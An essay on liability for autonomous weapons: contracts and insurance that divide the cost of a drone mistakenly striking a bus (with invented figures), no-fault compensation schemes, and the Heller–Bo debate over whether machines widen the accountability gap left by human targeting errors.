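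Indemnities can also protect the manufacturer. American agencies may promise to cover contractors for unusually hazardous risks, and a briefing paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells discusses indemnification as one way contractors can limit their liability. If a state makes such a promise for an autonomous weapon and also compensates the victims, the company pays nothing, even if it designed the weapon badly.

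Insurance would spread the cost and could make weapons safer, because an insurer might ask for test results and charge more for an untested model. However, ordinary liability policies commonly exclude losses from war, and an insurer cannot set a sensible price if the test results are secret.

The following example uses invented figures. A drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills six people, and a war torts tribunal orders the state to pay $3 million. The manufacturer had never tested the model on buses, while the commander had sent the drone over a busy road. An arbitrator assigns 60 per cent of the loss, or $1.8 million, to the manufacturer. What it actually pays depends on the contract:

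| Contract | Manufacturer pays | Insurer pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right of recovery | $0 | $0 | $3 million |
| Manufacturer repays its share | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Manufacturer repays its share, up to $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Manufacturer repays its share but has insurance for everything above $250,000 | $250,000 | $1.55 million | $1.2 million |
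| State has promised to cover the manufacturer | $0 | $0 | $3 million |

Suppose tests and retraining costing $900,000 would have prevented the attack. If the manufacturer had been certain that the attack would otherwise happen, paying for this work would have saved it money under the second contract but not under the other four. The state would have saved money by paying for the work under any of the five, so it has good reason to insist on testing if it knows that none has been done.

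In practice the accident would not be certain. If its probability were one in ten, the manufacturer's expected bill under the second contract would be $180,000, and it would skip the $900,000 tests. It would skip them even if it had to cover the whole expected loss of $300,000. That result depends on the tribunal's award of $3 million for the six passengers' deaths, whereas a rule requiring the tests would apply whatever the tribunal awarded.

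The manufacturer might also recover its costs by charging more for the drone. Competition limits this, since a rival with a safer model could expect fewer claims and charge less. But an army with only one possible supplier would pay for most of the manufacturer's mistakes.

Even with a good contract, a state may choose not to recover anything, because a lawsuit might reveal how the weapon works or bankrupt a small firm the army depends on. If the state pays victims voluntarily, the company may argue that it promised to repay only sums the state legally owed. A subcontractor that supplied the targeting software may have no contract with the state at all. If officials approved the drone without testing it on buses, the company will say they accepted the risk.

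A treaty could reduce these problems by requiring states to seek repayment from makers that broke a design rule or hid test results. Another possibility is to let victims claim from the state and the company together. Rethinking SLIC describes joint liability rules under which each defendant can owe the full amount, which the defendants then divide among themselves. It adds that nobody has tested such rules where one contributor to the harm is a robot, which cannot pay its share.

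### Payment and blame

Some countries compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch considered a similar scheme for victims of autonomous weapons, who would have to prove only that they had been harmed. It doubted that many governments would agree to this. It also thought such schemes suit risky products that benefit society, and was not convinced that autonomous weapons provide such a benefit. Its main objection was that accountability includes deterrence, moral blame and recognition that somebody has wronged the victim, and that payment without proof of fault provides little of these.

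Crootof responds by distinguishing fault from guilt. She uses "fault" to mean responsibility for a wrongful injury, which can exist even if nobody acted wickedly. A tribunal that held a navy liable for sinking the cruise ship would publicly recognise that the navy had wronged the passengers, though no officer deserved prison. If an officer had acted wilfully, prosecutors could still bring a war crimes case.

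She also argues that strict liability deters better than a negligence rule. Under a negligence rule, an army that follows the standard precautions pays nothing, however often it uses its weapons. Strict liability gives commanders a reason to launch less often, because every launch adds to the compensation the army can expect to pay. This assumes that the payments are large enough to affect commanders' decisions. Between 2001 and spring 2007, the United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilians it had harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, which is unlikely to have influenced how it fought.

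Her answer about recognition fits her first proposal better than her second. Under the first, a state pays only if it violated the law, so the family can take an award as recognition that the state did wrong, whereas under the second it also pays for lawful harm, and an award shows only that their relative died. The second scheme helps many more people, but Human Rights Watch's objection to it is stronger.

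Crootof thinks governments might accept such a scheme because they object less to paying compensation than to being called criminals. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 and paid $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting fault. She also warns that if no civil remedy exists when an autonomous weapon causes a disaster, public anger may lead courts to stretch the criminal law. Governments have not been persuaded so far, and *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) still describes their immunity from such claims as "near blanket".

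### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

The case for a special scheme assumes that autonomous weapons open a responsibility gap. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, denies that such a gap is unique to them. A soldier commits no war crime if he honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and destroys it, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. In Heller's view, a gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

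Marta Bo's 2025 reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, concedes that an accountability gap already exists but disputes the comparison between humans and machines. Armies have not settled what error rate they would tolerate from a machine, and they lack reliable figures for human targeting errors. People and software also prepare many attacks together. Bo cites a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. If Lavender marked the wrong man and an officer approved the strike, counting the death as purely a human error or purely a machine error would make little sense.

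Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that psychologists have studied human error enough to show how badly people decide under stress. Poor data and unrealistic training affect soldiers too, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and the state seeking to use it would have to prove this. He accepts that people may trust machines too much, but points out that they also ignore machines that are right. The rejoinder defends comparing the accuracy of weapons and soldiers but does not return to accountability.

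Heller establishes that an unpunished death is not enough to show that autonomous weapons are worse than soldiers. Critics have to show that the weapons make such deaths more common or harder to investigate. His claim that the weapons will make them rarer is still only a prediction. Bo shows that separate error rates for people and machines may mean little when the two work together. She does not show that the accountability gap is growing, and if the comparison really is impossible, her side cannot make it either. She is right, though, that an existing failure to hold people responsible is a poor reason to add to it. Two weapons with the same error rate can also differ in how easily investigators can find out what went wrong, for example because only one of them keeps a record.

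The exchange also bears on who should receive compensation. If soldiers' honest mistakes go unpunished just as often, it is hard to justify paying the family of someone killed by an autonomous drone while refusing a family whose relative died because a pilot made the same mistake. In 2016, Crootof answered that autonomous weapons are unusually unpredictable and would make a good test case. Her later proposal would cover both families without requiring either to prove whether the person or the software was to blame. The state would still need to determine which was to blame before it could recover anything from the manufacturer.
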